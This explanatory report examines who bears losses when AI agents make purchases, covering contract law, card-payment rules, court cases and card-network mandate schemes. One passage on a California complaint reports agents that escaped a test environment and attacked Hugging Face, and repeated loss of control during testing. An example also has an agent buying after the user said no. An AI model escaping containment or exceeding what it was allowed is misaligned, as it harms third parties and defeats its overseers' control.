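# Who bears the risk when software agents make decisions: contracts, controls, audits and insurance

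## What changes when software makes the decision?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf in ways that have outside effects, such as paying a merchant, booking a flight, agreeing a price with another company's software or editing a live database. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead people, but a person still has to act on the answer before any money moves. An agent can act without that step, and if it chooses badly, somebody has to bear the loss.

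Card payments, automated share trading, product testing and surety bonds (a third party's guarantee that a contractor will finish the job) all came with ways of deciding who pays when something goes wrong, but nobody has yet agreed on one for software agents. At a conference in June 2026, Courtney Robinson, head of policy at the financial-data company Akoya, described liability as "wide open right now and being negotiated company to company" (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*).

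### The parties to a purchase

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, involves most of the parties in one small transaction. The user (the person or business for whom the agent acts) adds a payment card once and then asks a "dot", OpenAI's name for its personal agents, to buy something. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network (Visa, Mastercard or American Express) then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the purchase is charged to the real card. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card's details. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

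The merchant still controls pricing, delivery, returns and customer service. The bank that issued the card is still responsible to the cardholder, whose existing protections continue for what OpenAI calls eligible disputes, such as a defective item. OpenAI is the provider, the company that supplies the agent. For now it takes no cut of purchases, so it has no income from them to fund refunds.

OpenAI is also the model developer, the company whose AI model the agent runs on. In other cases, two different firms often fill these roles. A travel start-up may build its booking agent on a model it licenses from a laboratory, and when the agent misreads a date, the fault could lie in the model or in the instructions and tools the start-up added. A business that uses an agent in its own operations, or to deal with its customers, is a deployer. For example, an airline is a deployer if it lets software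 bargain with shoppers, and if a shopper also uses an agent, the sale has an agent on each side.

An agent's purchase also involves firms that buyers rarely notice. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists four fraud-screening companies and three payment processors that OpenAI is working with, because their systems may mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for fraud and decline it. An ordinary order for shoes can thus involve half a dozen companies, each with its own contract and its own view of what it promised.

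### From the transaction to the instruction

Card rules and sales contracts developed around a buyer who looks at a particular item and agrees to buy it at a particular price. The buyer's click or signature fixes the terms and serves as evidence in any later dispute. Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, told Fortune (2026) that Visa will still ask the same essential questions when an agent makes the purchase: whether the consumer really intended to make it, and whether the merchant processed it correctly.

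It is easy to tell whether a buyer intended a purchase when they have just pressed a button, but much harder when they gave an instruction on Monday and the software bought something on Thursday. The buyer meant to buy something, but whether they meant to buy that particular item depends on how one reads the instruction, and people write instructions loosely because they expect the reader to fill in the rest. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, describes the change as approval moving "from the transaction to the instruction". In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), she argues that this removes the assumption on which payments were designed.

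Contract law depends less than one might expect on a person reviewing each deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, already covers "electronic agents", a term broad enough to include any program that acts without human review. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that an AI agent can probably bind its user to a purchase, even where the seller also uses an agent and no human looks at the deal. The act has an important exception for buyers who had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Otherwise, the absence of a person at the checkout does not by itself undo the sale, though it does remove the point at which someone would have noticed that the sale was a bad one.

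In an invented but ordinary example from Wagman, a user asks an agent to plan a family trip within a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

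The three faults are of different kinds. If the family gave its dates, the flights are a plain error that anyone could check against the instruction. With the hotel, the agent missed a preference the family may never have stated, since few people think to specify a maximum distance from the sea. The missing bags resulted from a negotiation in which the airline's software may have done exactly what the airline wanted. A spending limit would have caught none of these faults. A rule against booking anything non-refundable without asking would have stopped the flights, but perhaps nothing else.

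It is hard to say who should absorb the loss for the same reason. Wagman names five candidates: the user whose request was unclear, the provider if its model misunderstood the request, the merchant whose software bargained the terms down, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment company that moved the money. There are proposals for choosing among them, but no rule yet.

A human check at the end could have caught some of the problems with the holiday. A user approving purchases through a screen like ChatGPT Wallet's, which shows the items, total and card, would catch the wrong weekend if the item line gave the date and the user read it. The user would learn about the drive to the beach and the baggage allowance only if the screen displayed them. A user who misses a problem and approves the purchase also creates a record of agreeing to it, which will probably make the loss harder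 to pass on to anyone else.

### Three kinds of loss

The holiday is an authorised but wrong purchase. The agent had authority to pay, and the goods or services arrived as ordered, but they do not match what the user asked for. Older practice deals with this kind of loss worst.

One case is the unauthorised payment, in which a thief uses a stolen card or takes over someone's agent and shops with it. Norman Menz, chief executive of the security company Flare, told the June panel that he expected criminals to hijack legitimate agents and also to run their own with stolen identities. The loss is familiar, even if the technique is new. US federal rules let cardholders challenge unauthorised credit card charges and certain billing errors. Among the businesses involved, the merchant customarily bears the loss from fraud in most online sales, where it never sees a physical card. According to Kahn,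 Ben Leventhal, who runs the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs, told the same panel that this would likely continue with agents for now.

It can be hard to classify a payment as unauthorised. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) starts with an instruction to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. Suppose the agent buys the shirt anyway. The user explicitly refused permission and would call the payment unauthorised. But if the user had earlier given the agent a card to shop with, the bank receives a valid credential from the user's own software, and nothing in the payment shows that the user had said no.

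A customer who authorised an agent to buy has no refusal to point to when it makes the wrong purchase. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, a consumer report from October 2026, relays a warning from several large banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, that customers may have to bear a charge if they allowed an AI to buy and it misunderstood them. Wagman, a little more cautiously, writes that existing dispute procedures may offer remedies but do not clearly establish who bears a loss caused by the agent's judgement.

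In practice, some merchants will refund the money. Matt Maher, founder of the research firm M7 Innovations, told the June panel that if his agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would complain to the Gap and expect a refund, whatever the terms and conditions said. He called this "perceptual liability". Retailers generally do treat loyal customers this way, and such refunds will probably settle many small cases. They are much less likely to help a family holding non-refundable flights, because the airline sold those seats at a lower price on the understanding that it would not have to refund them.

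The remaining kind of harm is to a third party, someone outside the transaction. An agent with access to shared systems might overwrite a supplier's records or break into a stranger's computer. Such break-ins have happened. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) lists OpenAI's own admissions that its models had committed cybersecurity breaches among the reasons customers may hesitate. Two long-standing areas of law can apply to third-party harm. Negligence law can make a careless business pay for damage to strangers, and product liability law divides responsibility for a defective product along the supply chain. The victim has signed nothing, so a clause limiting what the provider and deployer owe each other does not ordinarily limit the victim's claim. The claim is hard to prove, though, because the victim has to show whose carelessness or whose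 defect caused the damage, and the evidence is in other companies' logs.

### Four things to do with a risk

A person or company facing any of these losses can reduce the risk, assign it, pay someone else to take it, or bear it. People in the trade often fail to distinguish these options, and much of the confusion about agents comes from offering one as if it were another.

Reducing a risk means making the loss less likely or smaller. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers already use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size. In the holiday case, a prompt before any non-refundable booking would reduce the risk.

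Assigning a risk means deciding which of the parties already in the transaction pays if the loss occurs. A provider's terms of service may make the user pay for all of the agent's mistakes, such as booking a flight for the wrong weekend. This doesn't directly change how often mistakes happen, but it gives the user more reason to prevent them and the provider less. But US courts can refuse to enforce a contract so one-sided that it is unconscionable, and a provider cannot use its terms to remove the user's statutory right to get out of a transaction that gave no chance to correct an error.

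A risk can be transferred to an outsider, typically an insurer, who takes on the loss in return for a payment. The outsider must first underwrite the risk, which means judging it, setting its price and terms, and agreeing to bear it. Underwriting is difficult if nobody knows who would owe what. An insurer offering liability cover to the travel start-up needs some idea of whether the start-up, the airline or the family would have to pay for those flights. Wagman therefore treats clear assignment as a precondition for pricing and insurance.

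Somebody bears whatever risk is left. A large retailer may choose to bear it, setting money aside for refunds because that costs less than preventing every error. The family bears it by default, usually without having read the terms that assign the risk to them.

A confirmation prompt can both reduce risk and assign it. It gives the user a chance to catch a mistake, but it also helps the provider show later that the user agreed, which assigns any remaining risk to the user. Action logs have a similar dual use. A feature that a provider describes as protection may therefore protect the user, the provider or both.

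### How far delegation has gone

Most consumer agents still stop before the payment. Instant Checkout, OpenAI's first attempt at shopping inside ChatGPT, was announced in September 2025 and required the user to agree explicitly to each step (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI wound it down earlier in 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). Its successor, ChatGPT Wallet, keeps the restriction, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a security check on every purchase as a selling point. Access is currently limited to adult Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible US-issued cards.

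Other companies also require a person to check a purchase before an agent can complete it. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) describes how Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets browser agents fill in a checkout but place the order only after the buyer confirms. The payments company Stripe lets agents request money through its Link wallet, and its *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that a person must review each request before the agent receives a payment credential.

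Few of these companies expect to require approval for every purchase indefinitely. OpenAI expects users in time to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance. Stripe plans to let people choose when an agent can act without further approval. Forestell, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, imagines an agent asking a user who has approved a thousand purchases, "Do you want me to just not check?" Wagman thinks the requirement should be dropped, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. She may be right about convenience, but users are likely to review the thousandth purchase less carefully than the first, so the protection could weaken well before anyone formally removes it.

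Amazon already lets its assistant make one narrow kind of purchase without anyone approving it at the moment of payment. A shopper can tell the assistant to buy a particular pair of headphones when they are 30% off, and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". The order then goes through automatically when the price falls, and the shopper has 24 hours to cancel before it ships, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) listed the feature among Amazon's shopping tools in May 2026. The shopper has already chosen the product and the price, so the software decides only the day of purchase.

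Businesses are handing more decisions to agents. Mercury, a financial-technology company, offers a payment card for agents. A human must create the card, and the agent cannot raise its own limit, but it can make purchases within that limit without a person approving each one (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*). Mastercard has announced agents that buy services for a business. In Fortune's (2026) example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy from web and advertising providers for a launch campaign. OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy computing services on their own within limits the user sets, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The coffee shop's position is much closer to the family's than to the headphone buyer's, because it has set a purpose and perhaps a budget but left the agent to work out what a good campaign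 would be.

Amazon blocks outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced in the week of the Wallet launch that it would restrict them too. In a Visa survey that KSL cites, only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

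## Who bears the loss today if nothing special has been agreed?

In the United States, when a software agent makes an authorised but wrong purchase, the loss falls first on the user and usually stays there. This results from contract law and payment law together rather than from a single statute. Contract law upholds the sale, and payment law generally treats the charge as one the user permitted, so the user has to find an exception to one or the other. Most of the exceptions date from a time when the shop owned the machine and the customer made the mistake.

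### The sale usually stands

Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) lets two programs make a contract without a human reviewing it. A contract requires intention, which a program does not have. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafted the act, addressed this problem in its official comment by locating the intention in the programming and use of the machine, so that whoever sets the software to work has supplied the intention in advance.

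In one of the commissioners' examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and ships them. No employee reads the order, but the carmaker owes the money, just as it would if a clerk had typed it. This case is easy because the carmaker chose the part and the limits, whereas a family that asks for a beach holiday has chosen far less. The commissioners foresaw software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Every state except New York has adopted the act. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* lists the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Commercial Code, another set of model rules for the states, as other laws that apply to such sales.

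The United Nations' trade-law commission reached much the same position 25 years later in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide lists factors for identifying that person, such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from it. For a holiday booking, these point mostly to the family, though the travel start-up that supplied the agent controls more of the settings.

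The guide separates this question from liability. Even if the booking counts as the family's own, the family keeps any claim it has against the start-up for supplying a bad agent. A model law also has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, issued on 1 September, has no column for this model law, which suggests that no country had enacted it by then.

### Getting out of a mistaken sale

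The Uniform Act's exception for errors is narrow. Section 10 protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, and never sees a confirmation page, can escape the order if they notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have not benefited from them. A shop can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation page.

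When the family's own agent picks the wrong weekend, no individual has made an error in dealing with the airline's machine. The commissioners' comment calls this a system error. Under the comment, the ordinary law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 as covering the agent's own mistakes too. A court could agree, since official comments do not bind it, but the wording of the section weighs against that reading.

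A family that typed the wrong dates has a slightly better argument, because it made the error itself and could say that the booking software was the start-up's electronic agent. But the contract it wants to escape is with the airline, which received exactly the booking that the software sent.

The ordinary law of mistake is not much more promising. A US court can undo a contract over one side's mistake if the mistake went to the basis of the deal and that side did not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Booking the wrong weekend is serious enough for the family, but an airline that receives a routine booking has no reason to suspect a mistake, and a court may well think that people who delegate their booking accept the risk of a slip.

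### Why the software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, under that person's control. The agent owes duties of loyalty and care, and the person it acts for can sue if it breaks them. Software cannot agree to anything, owes nobody a duty and has no money. The Uniform Act's commentary and UNCITRAL's guide therefore describe automated systems as tools.

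The difference matters when the software exceeds its instructions, because treating it as a tool is harsher on the user than treating it as an agent. If a human assistant had bought the shirt that the shopper asked them only to find, the shop could hold the shopper to the sale only if the assistant had actual or apparent authority to buy it. Actual authority covers what the shopper told the assistant to do and what the assistant could reasonably understand that to include. Apparent authority arises when the shopper's own conduct leads the shop to reasonably believe that the assistant may buy. If the assistant had neither, the shopper owes nothing unless they later approve the purchase. A tool has no authority to exceed, so on a strict view the user is responsible for whatever it does.

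In practice the two approaches often give the same result. A user who forbade the purchase gave no actual authority for it, but a shop that received the user's payment credential can plausibly argue that the credential looked like permission.

The company that supplies the software can be a legal agent, although the software itself cannot. A start-up whose software books trips for customers resembles a travel agent. If a court took that view, the start-up would have to follow its customers' instructions and take reasonable care, and booking the wrong weekend would probably be a breach. How far agency law applies is still in dispute.

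Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's briefing from June 2026, concludes that no statute settles a dispute between a user and a provider over what the agent was allowed to do. A court would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin's example is a connecting flight that meets every preference the traveller gave but allows one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could argue that the request implicitly required a usable ticket. That argument is strong for an almost impossible connection but weak for a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and many real complaints will fall between the two.

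### A company answers for its own chatbot

Courts have been less forgiving when a company tries to deny responsibility for its own software. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

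Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He put the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares at C$650.88 and awarded that amount plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

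The decision does not bind other courts, and a better-prepared company might do better, since Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never submitted. The chatbot also only gave information, and Moffatt made the purchase. Even so, the reasoning makes it hard for any deployer to claim that its software is responsible for its own actions.

For the family on holiday, the case is most useful on the missing bags. If the airline's software had wrongly told the family's agent that bags were included, the airline would have made a false statement much as Air Canada did. Reliance would be harder to prove, because Moffatt read the chatbot's answer and flew because of it, while only the family's software agent received the airline's statement. A court would have to decide whether the family had relied on something it never saw.

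### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The law of mistake depends heavily on what each side knew, which is a difficult question when neither side had a person present. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading decision on this question.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. The program that posted these offers took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but did not update the program to match, which cut it off from outside prices. The number of offers on the exchange fell. On 19 April Quoine's systems calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

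The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran without supervision. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep working when the exchange had too few offers to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, although the ether was worth only about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

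B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial and, by a majority, on appeal. The judges found nothing in the exchange's terms that allowed Quoine to cancel the trades, though the appeal court overturned the separate ruling that Quoine had breached a trust. Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake, believing they were paying close to the market price, and that B2C2 must have known this.

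Nobody had been watching the trades, so the majority examined what the programmer knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made, so a firm that discovers the other side's mistake and leaves its software running to exploit it can also lose the deal. The majority decided that B2C2 had not contemplated exploiting such a mistake.

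Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting on the Singapore court, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article on the Singapore Law Review's website, he would have set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. On that test, Boonen's thinking when he wrote the code would not matter, and a price 250 times the market rate would probably be enough to set the contract aside.

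The majority's approach is hard to apply to AI agents. B2C2's program was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. The court treated this as significant, because the programmer's state of mind when writing such a program is relevant to every trade it later makes. An AI model bargaining for an airline might drop the bags from an offer even though nobody at the airline, or at the company that trained the model, ever considered baggage. It may have been told only to raise revenue. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine state of mind in such cases but left the matter to judges.

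Article 8 of the Model Law, an optional provision, is closer to Mance's view. A party may not rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. This would not help the family with the wrong weekend, because the airline had no way of knowing that the booking was unexpected. For the bags, the family would have an argument under article 8, and perhaps under the majority's test, if the airline had learned that shoppers' agents routinely overlook a missing baggage allowance and kept making offers that depended on that oversight.

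### Debit cards and credit cards

A cardholder who cannot undo the sale may still get the money back through the bank. In the United States, the chance depends on the kind of card.

Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the rules made under it, Regulation E. Under the regulation's text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes any transfer by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device can be a card, a PIN or a payment code, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* also includes other means of starting a transfer. The official commentary on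 the regulation gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the permission they had, in which case the consumer is fully liable.

A user who gives a debit card to an agent is therefore in much the same position as a parent who lends one to a teenager to buy milk. The fact that software is not a "person", and so cannot receive a card, does not make the transfer unauthorised. If the provider received the card, the provider is a company, and in law a company is a person. If nobody received it because the agent is only a tool, then the user made the transfer. Goodwin likewise concludes that the law presumes authority even when the agent does something the consumer never intended. To end that presumption, the user has to tell the bank, because on the wording of the rule, switching the agent off in the provider's app is not enough.

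The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z govern credit cards. A charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. That would leave credit cardholders little better off than debit cardholders. But Regulation Z, unlike Regulation E, also lets consumers dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer credits the account and in practice recovers the money from the merchant. Goodwin warns merchants that customers who just dislike what an agent chose have an incentive to claim one of these grounds.

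The likely results under the two sets of federal rules are as follows.

| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief used stolen card details | Unauthorised. The user loses no more than $50 after reporting a lost card within two business days, but can lose more after a late report | Unauthorised. The user owes $50 at most |
| The user asked the agent only to find a shirt, and it bought one | Authorised, unless the user had already told the bank to stop the agent | Probably authorised, because the agent appeared to have permission. The user could refuse the shirt and dispute the charge |
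| The agent booked flights for the wrong weekend | Authorised | Authorised. A dispute would probably fail, because the airline is providing the flights it sold |
| The hotel was not as its listing described it | Authorised, with no federal right to dispute the quality of the stay | Authorised, but the user can dispute the charge as a service not delivered as agreed |

If the family paid for the whole holiday by debit card, federal law gives it no claim on the bank for any of the agent's three mistakes. If it paid by credit card, it could open a dispute. It would have little basis for disputing the flights or the hotel, because the flights are on the dates in the booking and the hotel is where its listing placed it. The family's best case is over the bags, because it could argue that the original offer included them and the airline did not deliver what was agreed. The airline would reply that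 the agent accepted a later offer without bags, and it would probably be right unless the family can undo that acceptance. The card networks' own rules sometimes give cardholders more protection than federal law does.

Businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs commercial bank transfers. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. If a coffee shop's agent pays for the wrong advertising campaign by bank transfer, the shop will have to recover the money from the advertiser or the agent's provider.

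### Harm to strangers

If somebody else's agent overwrites a supplier's records, the supplier has to rely on negligence or product liability. In a negligence claim, it has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. In most US product liability claims, it can instead show that the product was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. But US courts are reluctant to make defendants compensate strangers for purely financial harm, and they have not settled whether software counts as a product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida has pleaded both negligence and strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, against OpenAI, though the suit concerns ChatGPT's safety, not a purchase.

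The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product. National laws implementing it are to cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can, in some circumstances, presume that a product was defective. These powers should help victims whose evidence is in the provider's logs. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

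The directive, however, covers few of the losses discussed here. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not exclusively for professional use, and loss of data not used professionally. A manufacturer could be liable if its agent deletes a family's photographs. A wrong hotel booking causes a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. Nor does it cover the supplier's ruined database, because the supplier is a business.

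Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law creates no new claim, so the victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants also keep their other arguments, including that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. A deployer can therefore still blame the provider, and the provider can blame the model developer.

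California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, centres on foreseeability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards for testing, missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and test environment. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

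As of early December 2026, the case was less than three weeks old and the state had yet to prove its allegations. The case also differs from a delegated purchase because the agents were not carrying out a customer's instructions. A finding that the attack was foreseeable could still make it harder for other developers to argue that an agent's damage to a stranger was unforeseeable. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws for court orders and civil penalties. The penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

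## What do card networks promise when an agent buys the wrong thing?

So far the card networks mostly promise to record what the user allowed. Google, Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all built ways to record a user's instruction so that nobody can change it later without detection, and merchants are starting to use records like these to contest refunds. Only American Express has promised to pay when an agent makes a mistake, and by early December 2026 that promise did not appear to be in force. The networks can change their rules without new legislation.

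### How a signed mandate works

A mandate is a signed digital record of what a user allowed an agent to do. The user's phone computes the signature from the record's contents and a secret key, which is a very long number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed. The phone normally signs only after a fingerprint or face check, so a valid signature is good evidence that the phone's owner was there.

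Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for using such records in purchases. The version Google published in September 2025 has separate procedures for when the user is present for a purchase and when the user is absent.

Suppose a user asks for running shoes and waits while the agent looks. The agent finds a pair, and the merchant draws up a basket listing the item, price, delivery address and refund conditions. The merchant signs the basket, committing to sell on those terms. The phone then displays the basket, and the user signs it too. The basket with both signatures is called the Cart Mandate. A smaller record, the Payment Mandate, goes to the card network and the bank to show that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The bank can consider both facts when deciding whether to approve the charge.

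If a user wants the agent to buy the shoes next week, when the price drops, there is no basket to sign yet, so the agent drafts an Intent Mandate, which the user signs before leaving. The mandate can set a price limit and an expiry date, name particular merchants or products, and require that the purchase be refundable. When the agent finds a match, it shows the merchant the mandate and completes the purchase, relying on that earlier signature. A merchant that doubts whether its product fits the request can require the user to come back and confirm.

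The refund requirement would have helped the family whose agent booked non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. If it had been set, any software handling the order could have detected that the fare didn't meet it. The family would still have had the wrong dates, but it could have cancelled for a refund.

An Intent Mandate also includes the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language. The user therefore signs the agent's version of the request, which may differ from what they typed or said.

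### Who sees which part

Mastercard's counterpart is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and aligned with AP2. Mastercard describes it as a "tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized" that consumers, merchants and card issuers can all rely on. It is a chain of credentials, each signed by a different party.

The card issuer, or another company that vouches for the user, signs the first credential, which links the user's account to the key on their phone. The user signs the second with that key. If the user is present, the second credential contains the final purchase and the chain stops there. If the user will be absent, it contains limits on what the agent may buy and names the agent's key. The agent later uses its key to sign a third credential for the actual purchase. Anyone who checks the chain can trace the purchase back to the limits, and the limits back to a real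 cardholder.

The agent produces the third credential in two parts. The merchant receives the part that describes the basket, and the payment network receives the part that gives the amount and the payee. This hides how much the user was prepared to spend from the merchant and what the user bought from the network. A mathematical link between the two parts lets an investigator confirm later that they belong to the same purchase.

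This is good for privacy, but it limits what a bank can catch. For the family's flights, the bank would see a payment to an airline within the agreed budget. The dates would be in the part sent to the airline, which has no reason to question them. Somebody would have to combine the two parts to find the mistake, and that would normally happen only in a dispute, after the family had paid.

EMVCo, the standards body that the card networks jointly own, is developing a common way for everyone in a card payment, including the bank, to find out what the consumer authorised an agent to do. Merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

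### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the user's key approved a particular record, and that the record has not changed since. This helps against a thief who doesn't have the key, a user who falsely denies placing an order, and a merchant who raises the price after the user approves it.

A signed Intent Mandate cannot show that the agent understood the instruction. Suppose a family asks for flights on the weekend of 12 June, and the agent writes 19 June in the mandate. A parent glances at the summary, sees the right destination and a total under $5,000, and signs. The agent then books flights for 19 June. Every signature is valid and the purchase matches the mandate. If the family complains, the mandate will be the airline's best evidence that they approved the date.

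The agent can also write the mandate correctly and then choose badly, which is easier to prove when the mandate is precise. Software can check definitively whether the basket matches a departure date, a maximum price or a requirement for a refundable fare. The user's signature on a phrase like "close to the beach" proves only that they approved it. A person or another AI model still has to decide whether 40 minutes by car is close, and reasonable people will disagree.

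Mandates are therefore much better at settling whether the user gave permission than whether the agent used it well. They help users who wrote down their conditions, because some purchases that would have been authorised but wrong become clear breaches of those conditions. For other users, mandates probably make a charge harder to dispute than it was before.

### Visa's requirements for agent platforms

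Under Visa's rules, as Goodwin summarises them, the platform (the provider whose agent places the order) must register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, and enforce controls that match what the user delegated. It must also record the instruction and the details of each transaction. These duties are meant to create a chain of authorisation that will stand up in a dispute.

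A platform that let its agent ignore a $200 limit would break these rules, and Visa could fine it. A platform that accurately recorded a vague request and then booked a poor hotel probably would not break them. The rules apply between Visa and the companies on its network, and a fine does not refund the user. A customer can still claim that a platform that complied with the rules broke its contract or exceeded its authority.

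Visa also introduced a Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, which helps a merchant's website tell a recognised shopping agent from other automated traffic. This makes the merchant less likely to block a real customer by mistake, but the protocol does not show whether the agent has chosen well.

Neither Visa nor Mastercard has promised to cover agents' errors. Payments Dive reported in April 2026 that analysts had asked Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, about American Express's promise. He replied that Visa would "adapt and evolve our capabilities and our rules" as the technology matured, with the agreement of everyone involved. A Mastercard spokesperson said consumers could expect the same security, fraud protection and dispute resolution whether a person or an AI agent made the payment.

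Ordinary card protection isn't meant to cover buyers who choose badly. Someone who books the wrong weekend by hand has no claim against Mastercard. If the network gives agent purchases the same protection and treats the agent's choice as the user's own, the family recovers nothing for the flights.

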